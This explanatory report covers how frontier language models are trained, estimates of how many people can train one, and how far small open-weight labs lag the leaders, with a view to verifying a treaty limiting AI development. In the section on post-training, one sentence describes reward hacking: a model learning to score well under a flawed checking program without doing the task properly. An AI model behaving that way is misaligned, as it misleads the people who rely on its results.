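# Small teams with near-frontier AI models, and what they show about how many people can train one

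## How a large model is trained, and why a treaty would care who can do it

A large language model is a computer program that continues text by predicting what comes next. It consists mostly of billions of numbers, called parameters or weights. Engineers train the model by running enormous amounts of text through it on specialized chips and adjusting these numbers, batch by batch, to improve its predictions. Chatbots and coding agents run on these models. Researchers call the most capable general models at a given time frontier models, so the standard rises whenever a better one appears.

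OpenAI, Google and Anthropic employ thousands of people. The Chinese company DeepSeek and a few other labs have built models nearly as good with far smaller staffs. If governments ever agreed to limit AI development, they might check compliance partly by keeping track of the people able to train such models. That would only help if few people could do it, which depends on what the work involves.

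### The stages of training

*K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) documents six models built at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi, the largest with 375 billion parameters. The project is a convenient worked example because its makers published nearly everything about it.

The work starts with data. The team's main corpus held 22 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) of web pages, code, mathematics, scientific writing and text in many languages. Roughly 10 trillion tokens of its training text were synthetic, meaning generated by AI models. Data specialists write the filters, remove passages that overlap with test questions, and decide how much of each kind of text to include. *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), a guide by Hugging Face, a company that trains and hosts open models, ranks this curation as by far the most influential part of the job.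 The effects of these choices are hard to guess. For example, adding research papers from the preprint server arXiv can make a small model worse, apparently because their style is so narrow, even though they look like ideal training text.

The main run is too expensive to repeat, so researchers settle its design on small models first. The K2 Team had planned to use about the same batch size (the amount of text behind each adjustment of the parameters) as DeepSeek-V3, a well-documented earlier model. It tested scaled-down batch sizes on three small models and found that halving the batch cut the training loss, a measure of prediction error, by 3 to 5 percent. On text held back from training, the gain was about 1 percent for one model, less than half a percent for another, and slightly negative for the third, but the team still chose to halve the batch. Research scientists make dozens of decisions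 like this before a run begins, usually on similarly mixed evidence.

Pre-training comes next and uses most of the computing power. The model predicts the next token, and the software compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts every parameter slightly. For the largest K2-Horizon model, this happened 450,000 times, over 15.1 trillion tokens. This stage needs engineers who can make thousands of chips work as one machine. A model of this size does not fit on a single chip, so the K2 Team split each layer across the eight chips in a server, where the connections are fastest, and divided the text among the servers.

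Long runs also go wrong. Near step 199,555, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. The run resumed from a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) about fifty steps earlier. In five of the six attempts that got that far, the loss spiked again at almost the same place. Going back to step 196,000 fixed the problem. About a thousand steps later, the run got stuck again and restarted from one checkpoint more than forty times before a deeper rollback worked. The team deliberately left the monitoring software with no limit on such restarts, because repeated failure at one step signals that an engineer should decide how far to rewind.

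Many developers now add a stage called mid-training, which uses more carefully chosen data. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) lists Qwen3-Coder-Next, GLM-5, Kimi-Dev and Composer 2 among the coding models that had a mid-training stage. In K2-Horizon, mid-training also increased the amount of text the model can handle at once from about 8,000 tokens to about 512,000.

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text fluently but is generally not yet suited to practical use, according to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). Post-training makes it useful, partly by having it imitate good examples and partly through reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a checking program scores the result, and training makes successful behavior more likely. If the checking program is flawed, the model learns to score well without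 doing the task properly. The K2 Team used reinforcement learning to train five copies of its largest model on search, office work, tool use, scientific reasoning and instruction following. It then merged the copies into one and finished with a round of training on examples. All of this took about 13 days of running time. The specialists at this stage are reinforcement-learning researchers and the engineers who build the practice tasks and checking programs.

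Evaluation runs alongside every stage of training, and it needs people who can design tests and recognize when the results are misleading. The developers of the mid-training recipe found that quick measurements on a base model did not reliably predict its performance after post-training, so they had to fully fine-tune each candidate in the same way to compare them. The K2 Team lists 20 core contributors under evaluation, 13 under pre-training engineering and 30 under post-training data. Many names appear under several headings, and the core list has just under 80 people in total.

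### Training compute, chips and mixture-of-experts

Training compute is the total arithmetic that goes into training a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each one an addition or multiplication of two numbers. A rule of thumb gives it from two facts about the model:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The research group Epoch AI tracks AI development, and its methods page, *Estimation*, explains where the 6 comes from. When the model makes a prediction, each parameter is used in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, which is 2 FLOP. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much computation, which adds another 4. The European Commission's guidelines on general-purpose AI models (2025) give a small example. Training a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens takes 6 × 3.8 billion × 3.3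 trillion, or about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP.

The word "active" matters because of a design called mixture-of-experts, which uses only part of the model for each token. In most layers of the largest K2-Horizon model, a small router picks eight of 192 blocks, called "experts", for each token, and one additional block always runs. About 23 billion of the model's 375 billion parameters are active at a time, so the rule gives about 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP for pre-training. Using all 375 billion would overstate the figure sixteenfold. The design reduces only the arithmetic, since the idle parameters still take up memory.

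AI chips are processors built to do this arithmetic in bulk, and a cluster is many of them joined by fast links. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, peaks at 989 trillion operations per second, and Epoch AI estimates that large training runs typically use 30 to 50 percent of that peak. At 40 percent, 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 1.5 million chip-hours, or 2,000 chips for a month. That is a lot of hardware for a university, but not for the industry. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped AI chips with the computing power of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

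### What a lab must have

A lab that wants to train such a model needs chips, money and know-how, and it can't always make up for a shortage of one with the others. With money, it can buy chips or rent them by the month, where export controls allow it. Buying 2,000 H100s would cost about $60 million at the 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16. The lab also needs money for salaries and failed experiments. Know-how is the ability to complete a large training run successfully, and it is the hardest of the three to measure because only some of it is written down.

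The written part is large and growing, and includes research papers, training code and the models themselves. A model is open-weight when its developer publishes the weights, so that anyone can download it, run it and inspect its design. Outsiders can use a closed model only by sending requests to the developer's service. Most open-weight releases leave out the training data and the reasons behind the decisions, so K2-Horizon is unusual in including its data, code and logs. But even a partial release gives other developers a lot to work from. The Chinese lab Moonshot started from DeepSeek-V3's design when it built Kimi K2, and the K2 Team started from the same design when it made its first guess at a batch size.

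The rest is tacit knowledge, the skill that people cannot fully put into words. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) quotes the philosopher Michael Polanyi's line, "we can know more than we can tell". People acquire this knowledge by doing the work and by working next to someone experienced, which makes the expert's time a bottleneck, as *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) points out. The two kinds of knowledge also depend on each other, since written instructions are never complete and applying them takes experience.

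Hugging Face describes model training as learning by doing, and expects a team that trains a model every quarter to improve much faster than one that does so every year. Published reports describe what worked but leave out problems such as a bug in the code that splits a model across chips, or a night spent on a data loader. Hugging Face's own team had to restart one run after a trillion tokens. The European Commission's guidelines for counting compute also exclude computing whose only product is lessons learned by humans, such as exploratory research and failed experiments in generating data. This is reasonable for measuring a model, but it makes the model's FLOP figure a poor guide to how much computing its makers used in learning how to build it.

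It is unclear how much of the skill is tacit, or how rare it is. The same playbook estimates that two or three people with enough computing power could now pre-train a model like Llama 3, which Meta released in 2024. The estimate covers only pre-training, and it comes from people who have already made the mistakes. Software may also be starting to supply some of the judgment. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models know what a training method will do to a run, as distinct from being able to describe or implement it. The researchers showed models the settings and first fifth of each of 682 real training runs and asked them to predict the rest. On smooth loss curves, the best models did about as well as the best statistical curve-fitter, and on the noisier curves of reinforcement learning they did much better. In a separate test of matching settings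 to curves, the five strongest of nine models were right more than 80 percent of the time, while three did no better than chance. No method could reliably predict which runs would fail, though that is probably the forecast an engineer would most want.

### Why governments would want to check, and where people come in

Governments might limit AI development because they fear it could make weapons of mass destruction easier to obtain or produce systems that humans can no longer control. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft of one such treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards human extinction as a likely result of the current course. The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a limit the largest K2-Horizon model would have broken, and places runs between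 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP under monitoring. It also restricts research, because better algorithms get more capability out of the same compute. A state that kept to such limits while a rival cheated could fall behind without preventing the danger. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) compares this problem to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties would both gain from cooperating but don't because neither can trust the other. Verification, meaning ways for each side to check that the other is complying, can make cooperation possible. The paper cites the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, which became possible after new methods of verifying missiles had widened the options.

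Most verification proposals focus on chips and data centers, since hardware is easier to control than data or algorithms. The other source of evidence is the people who prepare the data and monitor the training run, who can talk or leave traces when they change jobs. People-based verification means checking compliance through interviews, whistleblowers, auditors and the tracking of relevant experts. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification, three of which rely on personnel: whistleblower programs, interviews and national intelligence work. These need little new technology, whereas the chip-based layers still need years of research. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) judge interviews and whistleblower programs likely to be effective and note that they have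 strong precedent. Baker and colleagues call their effectiveness unclear, because it depends on how many accomplices a cheating state needs, how loyal they are and how well they lie.

Small labs provide evidence about how many people a secret training project would need, and whether those people are rare enough for outsiders to keep watch on them. If the project had to recruit several hundred specialists from a small and well-known community, their disappearance from public work would be hard to hide. But if a few dozen good engineers with published recipes were enough, a government could probably find them among people nobody was tracking.

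## How many people can train a frontier model, and the argument from small labs

Published estimates of how many people can train a frontier model range from a few dozen to hundreds of thousands, mostly because they count different groups. Some count only those who could run a whole training project, some count everyone who works on one, and some count those who could learn to do the work.

### What the estimates count

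David Luan gave one of the lowest figures while he was head of Amazon's AGI research lab. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.) On the podcast Decoder, Heath asked him how many people in the world really know what they are doing (*Amazon is betting on agents to win the AI race*, 2025). Luan said it depends on how strict you want to be. He estimated that "probably sub 150" people understand the training of a frontier model as a whole and are people he would trust with a huge amount of computing power. He added another 500 or so who would be extremely valuable on a project led by some of the 150, so his total is under a thousand.

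Luan's count is a guess, but he was in a good position to make it. He ran research and engineering at OpenAI when it built GPT-2 and GPT-3, then led Google's work on large language models. His career might also bias the count, since he presumably knows the veterans of American labs much better than their counterparts in China.

Other low estimates are less well supported. Reuters' *OpenAI, Google, xAI in fierce battle for superstar AI talent* cites eight sources who put the elite group at anywhere from a few dozen to around a thousand people. *Million-dollar salaries, billion-dollar stakes* (Mealha, 2026) says that perhaps a few hundred people can build frontier systems at scale, but gives no source.

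Scher and colleagues needed a broader count because their draft treaty would have governments interview researchers and monitor where they work. They added up the contributors that developers credit on six models and got 2,708: 470 for OpenAI's GPT-5, 1,135 for Google's Gemini 1.5, 559 for Meta's Llama 3, 199 for DeepSeek-V3, 177 for Alibaba's Qwen3 and 168 for Moonshot's Kimi K2. They raised the total to about 5,000 to allow for companies such as Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI, which do not publish enough detail. The count covers technical staff and presumably includes many specialists who could not run a project themselves. Scher and colleagues also say that a much smaller group, probably in the hundreds, is critical to frontier development, but the only support they cite is Luan's remark, so this isn't an independent estimate.

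Scher, a member of that team, later gave a wider range. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) puts the number of researchers relevant to frontier development in the thousands or tens of thousands. It uses the same 2025 figures, so the new range reflects a choice about which researchers to count. The estimate assumes that humans, not AI systems, still do most of the research.

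Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, estimates that the company could probably find many thousands of capable people, and that tens or hundreds of thousands exist worldwide (Ma 2025, *Sam Altman says the AI talent war is a bet*). This is a much larger number, and he was talking about people who could discover the remaining ideas needed for superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), which sounds harder than repeating a known recipe. But he was counting people with talent, and if the top companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, most of those people have never worked on a frontier model. He also had a motive to play down the value of famous researchers, since Meta was trying to hire OpenAI's.

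| Group | Estimated size | Source |
|---|---|---|
| People who could lead the training of a frontier model | Under 150 | Luan, in Heath |
| Others who would be extremely valuable on such a project | About 500 | Luan, in Heath |
| Technical staff at top AI companies | About 5,000 | Scher and colleagues |
| Researchers relevant to frontier development | Thousands or tens of thousands | Scher |
| People who attend top AI conferences | About 70,000 | Scher and colleagues |
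| People with the talent to make major discoveries | Tens or hundreds of thousands | Altman, in Ma |
| People with at least basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions or tens of millions | Scher and colleagues |

These groups are roughly nested, so the numbers could all be right. The largest group has little to do with training models. Its estimate is based on figures such as the 8 million users of Hugging Face's platform and the 4.8 million people who have taken a well-known machine-learning course. Scher and colleagues also count about a million employees at the main chip and hardware companies, but that group falls outside the nesting because making chips takes different skills from training models.

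How quickly people move from the larger groups into the smaller ones matters as much as the size of each group. Luan said that some of the best people in the field had started only three or four years earlier. He also said that newcomers from physics or quantitative finance can make a big difference very fast if they work alongside a few people who have already learned the lessons of earlier training runs. So his figure of 150 describes the middle of 2025, and some of the juniors he had in mind will have joined that group since then.

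### The case for concentration

Luan says the number is small because the work is hard to divide. In ordinary software, one engineer can write the feature that saves a document while another works on cloud storage. With a model, everyone's work ends up in the same set of weights. A decision in pre-training can change what reinforcement learning achieves months later, sometimes unpredictably, so a project needs people who understand how all the stages interact. Adding average engineers doesn't supply that understanding and may make coordination worse.

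People seem to gain this kind of judgment mainly from large training runs, which few organizations can afford. Scher notes that people in the industry say many ideas that do well in small experiments scale poorly. A graduate student with eight chips can learn a lot about small models but can't find out which of those lessons still hold for a model a thousand times larger.

Career histories also suggest that the skill is uncommon. In *Pathways to AGI*, Fletcher and Khan (2026) mapped the jobs, research collaborations and investments that connect the leading developers. The network, which they describe as small and dense, links about 60 named people, all in important leadership roles, to about 40 organizations. OpenAI is at its center, with more arrivals and departures than any other organization. Google Brain, a research group now part of Google DeepMind, was the main training ground between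 2013 and 2022. Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei both went from Google Brain to OpenAI. Sutskever later co-founded Safe Superintelligence, and Amodei left with a group of senior colleagues to start Anthropic. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines Lab with several of the people behind GPT-4o, and three of them went back to OpenAI together in January 2026. If the skill were common, new labs could presumably hire their leaders from many more places.

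This evidence is weaker than it looks, because Fletcher and Khan built the network around prominent people. The leaders of a young industry would probably have worked together even if thousands of less famous engineers could do the same job. Their account of who moved where also leaves out Chinese labs, which provide most of the opposing evidence. They treat the French company Mistral as a partial exception because its three founders came from Google DeepMind and Meta rather than OpenAI, but all three had still learned the work at a very large company.

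A dense network also spreads knowledge, because people take their experience with them when they change jobs. The founders of Thinking Machines Lab had spent only three or four years at OpenAI on average. When Luan left Amazon, he said that technology and people from Adept, his former start-up, now drive work on AI that operates computers at every major lab, according to CRN's *Amazon AI Lab Head, Nova Act Creator And Former OpenAI Exec Departs*. That is a departing executive's boast, but even a weaker version would mean that one start-up had supplied several competitors with people and technology.

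The pay offered to top AI researchers also suggests that they are hard to replace. Reuters found that top OpenAI researchers regularly received more than $10 million a year and that Google DeepMind had offered $20 million. Top engineers at big technology companies averaged about $540,000 in salary and stock. Altman said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of Thinking Machines Lab, turned down a Meta package that included bonuses worth $1.5 billion, though he joined Meta a few months later.

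The offers are good evidence that experienced people are scarce relative to demand right now, but much weaker evidence of how many people could do the work. A company that plans to spend $10 billion on computing would gain $200 million from someone who made that spending 2 percent more effective, so even a mild shortage can produce enormous salaries. Companies are also in a hurry. Luan expected the next couple of years to decide much of the competition, which leaves little time to train juniors. Altman also complained that some companies were chasing "a few shiny names". The same bidding could happen whether 150 people were qualified or 2,000, as long as every lab wanted the same ones this year.

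A shortage of chips may explain some of what looks like a shortage of people. Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall* (2025) observes that star researchers with billions from investors still struggle against Google and OpenAI, because frontier work also takes massive computing power, data and the ability to absorb prolonged losses. Luan, for example, had the know-how, and Adept had raised $450 million, but he took most of its technical team to Amazon because he thought each of the main remaining research problems would need a cluster costing tens of billions of dollars. So the small number of companies that train frontier models is poor evidence that only a few groups of people know how.

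### The argument from small labs

Against all this stand the labs that have built strong models without thousands of employees or a staff of famous researchers. DeepSeek, with its 199 credited contributors, is the usual example. Written out in full, the argument goes:

1. Some labs outside the leading companies have come close to the frontier.
2. Their teams were small.
3. Their budgets were modest.
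4. Their staff had not learned the work at a leading lab.
5. They did not depend on the leading labs' discoveries.
6. Therefore, the know-how for training frontier models is widespread.

People who make this argument often stop after the third premise. The first three premises are about whether an organization needs great size or wealth to train a frontier model. If training one took 3,000 employees or years of expensive mistakes, only a few organizations could attempt it, however many individuals had the skill. But all three premises could be true even if only a small group of people had the know-how.

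The first premise also has to define "close" in months, since it could mean three months behind or eighteen. A lab that is close today has to keep improving to stay there. Luan suggested that a newcomer can catch up without mastering everything the leaders know if the standard method changes. Established labs then have to throw away some of their earlier optimizations, while the newcomer can go straight to the new method. He thought DeepSeek had done this with reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer.

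The fourth premise concerns know-how that engineers take from one employer to another. If DeepSeek's key engineers had all spent five years at Google, DeepSeek's success would show only that former Google employees had moved to another company, and *Pathways to AGI* describes many such moves. The premise is strong if the engineers learned large-scale training on their own, or from colleagues who had. Because it is about individual careers, anyone with the engineers' names can check much of it.

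The fifth premise is harder to check because ideas travel in many ways. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* lists gossip between researchers, job moves, and reconstruction from public information. A small academic team came fairly close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release and with limited public information. Several labs followed OpenAI soon after it released o1, the first reasoning model. Epoch AI also suggests that a breakthrough can help competitors even if they learn nothing about the method, because they are willing to put effort into something once they know it is possible.

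If the fifth premise fails, the small labs would still show that a fair number of groups can match a leader's model some months later, but not that those groups could have built it first. Whether this weaker conclusion is enough depends on what a treaty is meant to prevent. It would be enough if the concern is a government secretly copying last year's best model, since that requires only the ability to reproduce what a leader has already done.

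### A small team is not a large pool

Even if all five premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow yet, because we can't infer how many people could do the work from how many one project needs. A difficult mountain might take a team of four, whether forty climbers in the world could manage it or forty thousand.

Luan calls tiny teams with lots of computing power the correct recipe for a frontier lab, and he thinks fewer than 150 people are capable of leading one. These views are consistent. If the work depends on a few exceptional people and extra staff get in the way, the best labs will be small because good people are rare.

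A small pool of people could still staff many labs. Luan would surround juniors with "a couple of folks" who have been through earlier training runs. If a project needs five people from his group of 150, the group could staff thirty projects. So even the lowest estimate from a named expert would allow for many more organizations capable of training a frontier model than exist today, if they could get the chips and the 150 were willing to spread out.

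The small labs do establish a minimum for how many people have helped to train strong models. The lists for DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 and Kimi K2 contain 544 names, so unless many people appear on more than one, the total is at least several hundred in China alone. That is more than Luan's figure of 150, but not everyone who helped could necessarily lead such a project. If ten people on each list could, the total would be thirty, well below Luan's figure.

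Going from this minimum to the claim that the skill is widespread would take evidence about recruitment. A lab that hired ordinary graduates and had them training large models two years later would suggest that many people could learn, while a lab of the same size that had already hired nearly every suitable person in its country would suggest the opposite. It would also help to know how many labs had the chips and failed. Labs that fail mostly don't publish their results, so the visible cases probably make the skill look more common than it is. But many good engineers have never had access to a few thousand chips, and nobody knows how many of them could train a large model.

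## How far behind the frontier the small labs are

Some labs outside the leading companies have come close to the frontier, which is the starting premise of the argument from small labs. Published estimates of their lag range from under two months to about ten months. Most of that spread comes from researchers' choice of tests and dates.

### How to measure a lag

A lab's time lag is the time between the first model to reach a level of capability and that lab's own first model to reach it. To measure it, researchers take a model that scored S on some test and came out on date D. They then look for the earliest date T on which a leading lab's model had scored S or higher:

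lag = D − T

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares two recent models on the Progress Index, a scale from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that allows comparisons over several years. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337. The first proprietary model to reach that score was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, on September 1, 2026. Moonshot published Kimi's weights 64 days later, on November 4.

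Measuring the lag to other dates would be just as defensible. Moonshot had already unveiled the model on October 23, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026), which gives a lag of 52 days. Kimi was still the best open-weight model on December 3, so anyone who wanted the best downloadable model that day was 93 days behind.

These figures are all backward-looking. Forecasts of how long Moonshot will need to match today's best model are much less certain. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) made both kinds of estimate in July. Moonshot's newest model was then about five months behind by the backward-looking measure. But on the trend at the time, Moonshot would not match Claude Mythos Preview until late December, more than eight months after Anthropic announced it in April.

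### What the main measurements find

Epoch AI measures lag with its Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). The index gives each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, then looks for the values that best predict all the observed scores:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model should score 50 percent on a benchmark whose difficulty equals the model's capability. The slope sets how quickly scores rise as models improve. Because the index puts every benchmark on the same scale, it can compare models tested on different benchmarks.

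In October 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had lagged the frontier by an average of three months since January 2023. In May 2026, it found an average lag of four months since the start of that year. To measure the lag on a given day, the researchers took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the record-holding model was not significantly better. They used a generous standard, counting an open-weight model as level if it beat the older model in at least 5 percent of resampled versions of the data. When they required the open-weight model to have the higher score outright, the average lag rose from four months to six.

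Individual benchmarks can show longer lags. One way to measure the lag is to count the time between a closed model passing a threshold, such as 40 percent, and an open-weight model passing the same one. Across 17 benchmarks and about 110 threshold crossings, open-weight models in 2026 were roughly 4 to 6 months behind on public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see.

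Raschka gets shorter lags from the Progress Index. Several flagship open-weight models were two to six months behind when their weights came out, including DeepSeek-R1 at 130 days and Kimi K3 at 95. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) puts the lag at about 4.4 months, using data from the evaluation group METR on the length of the tasks models can complete, measured by how long they take people. That length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, so a 4.4-month lag means the best closed models can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open ones can (2^(4.4/5.5)).

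The amount of capability a month represents also changes. In the first five months of 2026, the average gap on Epoch AI's index was 8 points, or four months. Anthropic later gained the same 8 points in less than two and a half months. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 166 (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), and by November 11 Fable 5.2 had scored 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

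Researchers also disagree about whether the lag is shrinking. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, divide the history of language models into three eras. They find that in each new era, open-weight models caught up with the first closed model about twice as fast as in the era before, taking 8.5 months in the reasoning era and 4.8 months in the current era of agents. But on the 17 benchmarks, the lag was shortest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and has grown since. Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, sees a steady lag of about six months and expects it to stay between six and nine months.

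The evidence that the gap is narrowing rapidly is fairly weak. It consists of only three data points, one for each era, and the last depends on measuring from Claude Opus 4.5. GPT-5.2 scored higher on the same tests, and open-weight models took six months to pass it. Lags for older models are also unreliable. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) finds that DeepSeek-V3 was 9.8 months behind on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index in December 2024, the longest lag in the series. But in Epoch AI's October 2025 scores, the first closed models to score higher than DeepSeek-V3 were OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, which were only three and a half months older. The gap appears to narrow much faster if the trend starts from the first figure rather than the second.

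### Why the answers differ

Developers can tune a model to public tests by training it on tasks that closely resemble them, which raises its scores more than its usefulness. Lambert mentions many complaints of this kind about Alibaba's Qwen 3.5, and thinks the leading American labs have a better sense of which capabilities matter. Private tests are harder to tune for, which probably explains much of the gap between public and private test results.

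The private tests' estimate of 8 to 10 months may be somewhat too high. To keep their questions secret, testers often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies, and a badly configured host can make a model perform worse than it should. OpenAI also had some access to FrontierMath, one of the private tests, which would make the lag look longer than it is.

The choice of tasks matters at least as much, and Kimi K3's measured lag varies widely with it. When Moonshot announced the model in July 2026, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that an American lead of six to twelve months might have collapsed. scaling01's estimate of a lag of only 1.2 to 1.6 months on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index seemed to support this, but agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58 percent of that index. On a preliminary version of Epoch AI's index, Kimi K3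 was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind, and on FrontierMath it was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

Kimi K3 was also well behind in hacking. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that it scored 32.2 percent on a set of British and American tests on which top U.S. models averaged 76.2 percent. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), finds that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 was four months behind on 70 short hacking tasks and nearly seven months behind on longer simulated attacks, including a 32-step one that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI treats the longer tests as weaker evidence because it has only a few of them.

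Models also come out at irregular intervals, so a tiny difference in score can change the lag by months. On Epoch AI's May 2026 index, Zhipu's GLM-5.1 scored 149.9, just below the 150.0 of OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025, so GLM-5.1 counts as eight months behind. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Max came out two weeks after GLM-5.1 and scored 150.2. Because that is just above GPT-5, Qwen is compared with a later model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025, and counts as only five months behind. Each score is uncertain by several points, so GLM-5.1 and Qwen may well be equally good.

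Release dates are a poor guide to when a lab could first build something. A better comparison would take the time between the two labs' releases, add the time the leader waited between finishing its model and releasing it, and subtract the follower's wait. GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release, according to Cloutier and colleagues. They also estimate that 114 days passed between the end of training for Mythos and the release of Fable 5, which scaling01 thinks is probably a smaller model derived from Mythos. Amazon's open-weight model Ergo matched Fable 5's score 175 days after Fable 5's release. Counting from the end of Mythos's training would make that 289 days, minus the time Amazon spent testing Ergo.

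The leading labs also have models that they have not released, or have released only to selected users. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026, six weeks before its announcement. Epoch AI warns that its estimates may understate the true lag for this reason. Nobody outside the labs can correct for this properly, because small labs may have private models too. Counting all these models would probably lengthen the estimated lag, since careful safety testing and limited releases are more common at the leading American labs.

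### The lag of the small labs alone

All these studies compare open-weight models with closed ones, not small labs with large ones. Alibaba, Meta and Amazon, which are among the largest companies in the world, have all published open-weight models. The open-weight figures would also exclude a small lab that keeps its weights private.

This matters less for 2026, because labs much smaller than Alibaba made most of the best open-weight models. On Epoch AI's scores, the open-weight lead seems to have passed from DeepSeek to Moonshot in January, to Zhipu in early April and back to Moonshot two weeks later. So the four-month average for early 2026 is already close to a small-lab figure, but the three-month average from October 2025 is not, because it includes a period when Meta's Llama models usually led.

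The table shows each lab's lag, calculated by applying the lag formula to the same scores. Each lag is a minimum, because some models have too few public results for an index score, and one of them may have reached the same level earlier.

| Model | Lab | Released | Score | Earlier model with a higher score | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (updated) | DeepSeek | May 2025 | 142.2 | o1, December 2024 | 5.3 |
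| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | December 2025 | 146.5 | o3, April 2025 | 7.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | January 2026 | 148.2 | GPT-5, August 2025 | 5.7 |
| GLM-5 | Zhipu | February 2026 | 146.6 | o3, April 2025 | 9.9 |
| GLM-5.1 | Zhipu | April 2026 | 149.9 | GPT-5, August 2025 | 8.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot | April 2026 | 151.6 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 5.0 |

These lags are longer than the four-month headline mainly because they use the stricter standard, under which Epoch AI's own average was six months. They could be longer still. OpenAI first presented o3 in December 2024, four months before its release, and counting from then would put GLM-5 almost fourteen months behind. (The version that OpenAI presented may have differed from the one it released.)

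DeepSeek-V4-Pro, from April 2026, has no score on that version of the index, and other estimates of its lag vary widely. yaroslavvb puts it 2.2 months behind, the smallest lag in that series. AISI found it five months behind on short hacking tasks and more than seven on a long one. CAISI, the U.S. government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, estimated a lag of about eight months across a broader set of benchmarks.

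Moonshot's later models did better. Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* calls K3 the closest an open model had come to the frontier since DeepSeek-R1, and says it came from a lab with far fewer resources than Anthropic or OpenAI. Kimi K3.1 Pro was then 64 days behind the frontier, while Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind on the same index, so money and size don't guarantee a short lag. Overall, the best small labs are probably four to eight months behind on broad tests, with shorter lags in coding and longer ones on private tests and in some kinds of hacking.

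So the first premise holds if "close" means within a year, but the small labs are not level with the leaders. Even Kimi K3.1 Pro was 31 points below the best public model on December 3.

### How close a treaty would need to measure

A six-month lag matters a great deal in a race between companies, but it may matter very little to a treaty, because a treaty might set a fixed limit on capability while the frontier moves on. A lab that is a year behind the leaders should pass that limit a year after they do. For such a treaty, a lab is frontier-class if its lag is shorter than the time since the leaders passed the limit.

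Advanced hacking abilities can spread beyond the frontier labs within months. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview in April 2026 because it was the first model that could build sophisticated exploits (programs that use a security flaw to break into software) from start to finish on its own. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 could also build complete exploits by September. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, but Epoch AI's own tests support the claim. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3 produced working exploits for six releases of the Firefox browser at roughly $1,000 each. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* still places the model more than half a year behind the frontier in hacking.

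A lab three years behind the frontier could still break a treaty that set a low limit on training compute, such as the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in Scher and colleagues' draft. The draft uses compute as a proxy for capability. GPT-4, released in 2023, used about twenty times that much compute, by Epoch AI's estimate. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model Meta released in July 2024, also slightly exceeded the limit, with about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and Epoch AI scored it below the June 2023 version of GPT-4.

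The measured lags may not hold under a treaty. Small labs currently learn from the leaders' products, partly through distillation (training a model on another model's outputs), so they might progress more slowly if the leaders stopped. But that would not help keep small labs below a limit the leaders had already passed, because the models to learn from would already exist.

A low limit would also apply to labs that the lag studies leave out. Of the 324 open models that yaroslavvb tracked, only 23 set a new open-weight record on release, and the lag figures cover only those 23. The same few labs made some of the other 301, but a treaty with a limit at the 2023 or 2024 level would have to account for everyone else who made them.

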